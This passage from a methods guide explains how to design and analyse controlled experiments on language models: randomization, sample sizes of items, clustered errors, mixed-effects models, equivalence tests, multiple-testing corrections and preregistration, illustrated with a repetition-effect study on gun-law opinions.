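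The researcher still needs to randomize anything the design doesn't balance, including which filler goes into each call and when each call runs. If all the filler calls ran on Monday and all the others on Friday, a change in the company's software on Wednesday would look like an effect of the text. Sending the calls in random order spreads such a change over all the conditions.

The researcher should also request a model by its dated version, where the company offers one, because a general name may later refer to a newer model. Gui and Toubia, for example, used gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. A model can still drift under a fixed name, as Huang found with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is worth resending some of the first prompts at the end to check for changes.

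### Why the number of items matters most

Model calls are cheap, so it is tempting to take a few political statements and ask about each of them thousands of times. That gives a very precise answer about those statements, but it doesn't show whether the effect would appear with others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the mathematics. In the terms of this experiment, let $n$ be the number of items, $x$ the true shift of an item, $\sigma^2$ the random variation in its measured shift with one call per condition, and $K$ the number of calls per condition. The standard error of the average shift is

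$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}.$$

More calls shrink only the second term. Suppose the true shifts of 40 items have a standard deviation of 0.2, so some policies move a lot and others hardly at all. Even with unlimited calls, the standard error cannot fall below $0.2/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.03$. The table adds the random variation for a model near 50% on every item, where $\sigma^2$ is 0.5.

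| Items | Calls per item and condition | Total calls for two conditions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 0.047 |
| 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.032 |
| 160 | 10 | 3,200 | 0.024 |

With 160 items and 3,200 calls, the estimate is more precise than with 40 items and 80,000 calls.

Miller's formula also gives the number of items needed to detect a shift $\delta$. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level requires about $7.85 \times \text{Var}(x)/\delta^2$ items, ignoring random variation between calls. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a shift of 0.08 requires about 50 items and a shift of 0.03 requires about 350. An experiment with 40 items could therefore easily miss the repetition effect of 0.04 in the gun-law example.

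Adding items means more writing, because each one needs its own texts. Five arguments on each side of 160 policies make 1,600 passages before any paraphrasing. A language model can write them, but someone has to check that the paraphrases keep their meaning. Yang and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can unintentionally change a text's emphasis.

Some items also overlap. A single argument may shift the answers to five questions about guns, in which case those questions provide less information than five on different subjects. Statisticians handle this with clustered standard errors, which treat related items as a group. On a reading test that asked several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

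Treating every answer as a separate observation is a more serious version of the same error. According to *GYROval* (2026), if each item has $m$ answers with correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1 + \rho(m - 1)$ times as large as it would be for independent answers. For 40 items with 40 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 8.8, so the 1,600 answers are equivalent to about 182 independent ones.

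Claims about language models in general require a large sample of models. According to *GYROval*, comparisons that treat 11 to 20 models as a sample have a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%, rather than the intended 5%. A study of four models can describe those four, but it provides little evidence about how a typical model behaves.

Miller advises against removing random variation by setting the temperature to 0. If the probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this rounds each one to a definite "yes" or "no" and triples the variance between questions. Reading the token probabilities removes the random variation without increasing the variance between questions, as long as the model answers without reasoning first.

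### A model for the answers

Once the data are in, a mixed-effects model can estimate all the conditions together. It combines effects that the researcher wants to estimate with random effects that allow for differences between items and texts. For the probability $p$ of "support", a suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_c + \gamma_f + a_i + b_{ic} + d_v.$$

Here $\beta_c$ is the effect of condition $c$, and $\gamma_f$ is the effect of answer format $f$. The random effect $a_i$ is how much the model favors policy $i$ to begin with, $b_{ic}$ is how far the effect of condition $c$ on that policy differs from its average effect, and $d_v$ is the effect of passage set $v$. The effect of repetition is $\beta_{\text{copies}} - \beta_{\text{one exposure}}$.

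Leaving out the term $b_{ic}$ assumes that repetition has the same effect on every statement, which may make the intervals too narrow. Bouleimen and colleagues' main model lets average ratings differ between statements and between feeds, but it doesn't let the effect of repetition vary between statements. Their intervals may therefore be too narrow, even though 100 is a good number of statements.

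### Showing that there is no effect

If the repetition effect is not statistically significant, the experiment may have been too small to detect it. In a very large experiment, an effect can be significant but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own data, which include more than 11,000 paired trials. A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that there is no meaningful effect.

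The researcher first chooses the smallest shift that would matter, for example 0.05. The effect counts as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. Suppose the estimated effect of repetition is 0.01. With 40 items and a standard error of 0.032, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so a meaningful effect is still possible. With 160 items and a standard error of 0.016, it runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so the researcher can rule out a meaningful effect.

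In a study of a sycophancy test, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports a confirmed null for the effect of position on Qwen3-4B's free-form answers, based on 196 items that bounded the effect within 4.5 percentage points of zero. It reports the effect as unresolved in the multiple-choice version, which had fewer items and a bound of 15.2 points.

Researchers need a reason for the limit they choose. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the differences between its two groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and also checked limits of 3 and 7 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* prefers to report the narrowest limit that the data support, because this leaves the researcher no threshold to choose. But as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out, such a limit only excludes larger effects and does not establish that the remaining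 ones are negligible. For opinion research, a limit chosen in advance is more useful, because readers want to know whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

### Many tests and hidden choices

Testing five effects in each of four models takes 20 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the effects reported as real. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison it runs, including any that the researcher leaves out of the report.

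A correction can't account for unreported tests, which are easy to run on language models. A researcher can try 30 prompts in an afternoon and publish only the one that worked. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn against this and recommend deciding separately how many prompts, repeated answers and models to use. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh instead run every defensible version of an experiment and examine how the results vary. Their analysis covers 2,592 combinations of choices such as persona, framing and temperature, for six models and three questions from an American election survey.

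Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for experiments on models. For the gun-law experiment, the plan should include the full texts, the model versions, the number of items and calls, the treatment of refusals, the main comparison and the smallest shift that would matter.

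A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment privately and then register it. With people this would be slow and costly, but with a model it may take minutes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. Nobody can have tried prompts on an unreleased model, so the experiment would be a genuine test. But the next model may refuse the questions or be saturated on the chosen items, so the plan would need rules for replacing those items.

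### Control against realism

This experiment differs from the way people ordinarily use a model. It presents five passages of equal length and requires a one-word answer about gun control, whereas real users upload a report, ask for a summary, argue with it and perhaps ask for advice an hour later. The effect in such a conversation could be much larger or smaller than in the experiment.

There is good reason not to treat a controlled experiment's numbers as estimates for everyday use, but researchers can't tell from a realistic conversation which of many possible causes produced a shift. The two methods therefore work best together. If repetition has an effect in the controlled version, researchers can add the same repeated passage to realistic tasks and see whether the effect persists. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly pairs questionnaires on sexism,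 racism and morality with practical tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. Combining realism and control in a single experiment is harder. In the simulated feeds of Bouleimen and colleagues, for example, the model's own reactions to the posts stayed in the context.

Gui and Toubia point out that adding controls to a prompt can itself change the decision. When they told simulated shoppers the price of a competing drink, the shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about things other than price. In another test, adding personal details one at a time made the predictions more accurate at first, then less accurate. In the gun-law experiment, an instruction to disregard the author's politics could similarly make the model focus more on them. Balancing the features over many prompts is safer because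 it controls for them without mentioning them.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model's hidden assumptions matter. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) replies to Gui and Toubia that people in experiments fill in missing details too. For example, an employer in a study who sees an applicant ask for high wages may assume that wages are high in general. On this view, the experiment still measures a real effect, but it is unclear whether the effect would appear in other settings.

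The reply is convincing when only the total effect of repetition matters, since random assignment is enough to measure it. If a company wants to know what happens when its assistant reads the same press release five times, it doesn't matter whether the model reacts to the repetition or to what it infers about the author. But a claim that repetition works through familiarity, and not through a guess about the author, requires further experimental conditions, such as telling the model that a technical fault duplicated the text.

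Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences between them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* presented five models with pairs of moral violations in both orders and asked which was worse. In 26 of 30 sets of choices, reversing the order changed the ranking of the moral values or whether the choices formed a ranking at all. After averaging over orders and sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and these rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. An average shift of 0.08 could likewise come from a model that shifts by 0.08 in every version of the prompt, or from one that shifts by 0.40 in a fifth of them and not at all in the rest. Publishing the shift for each version lets readers distinguish these cases.
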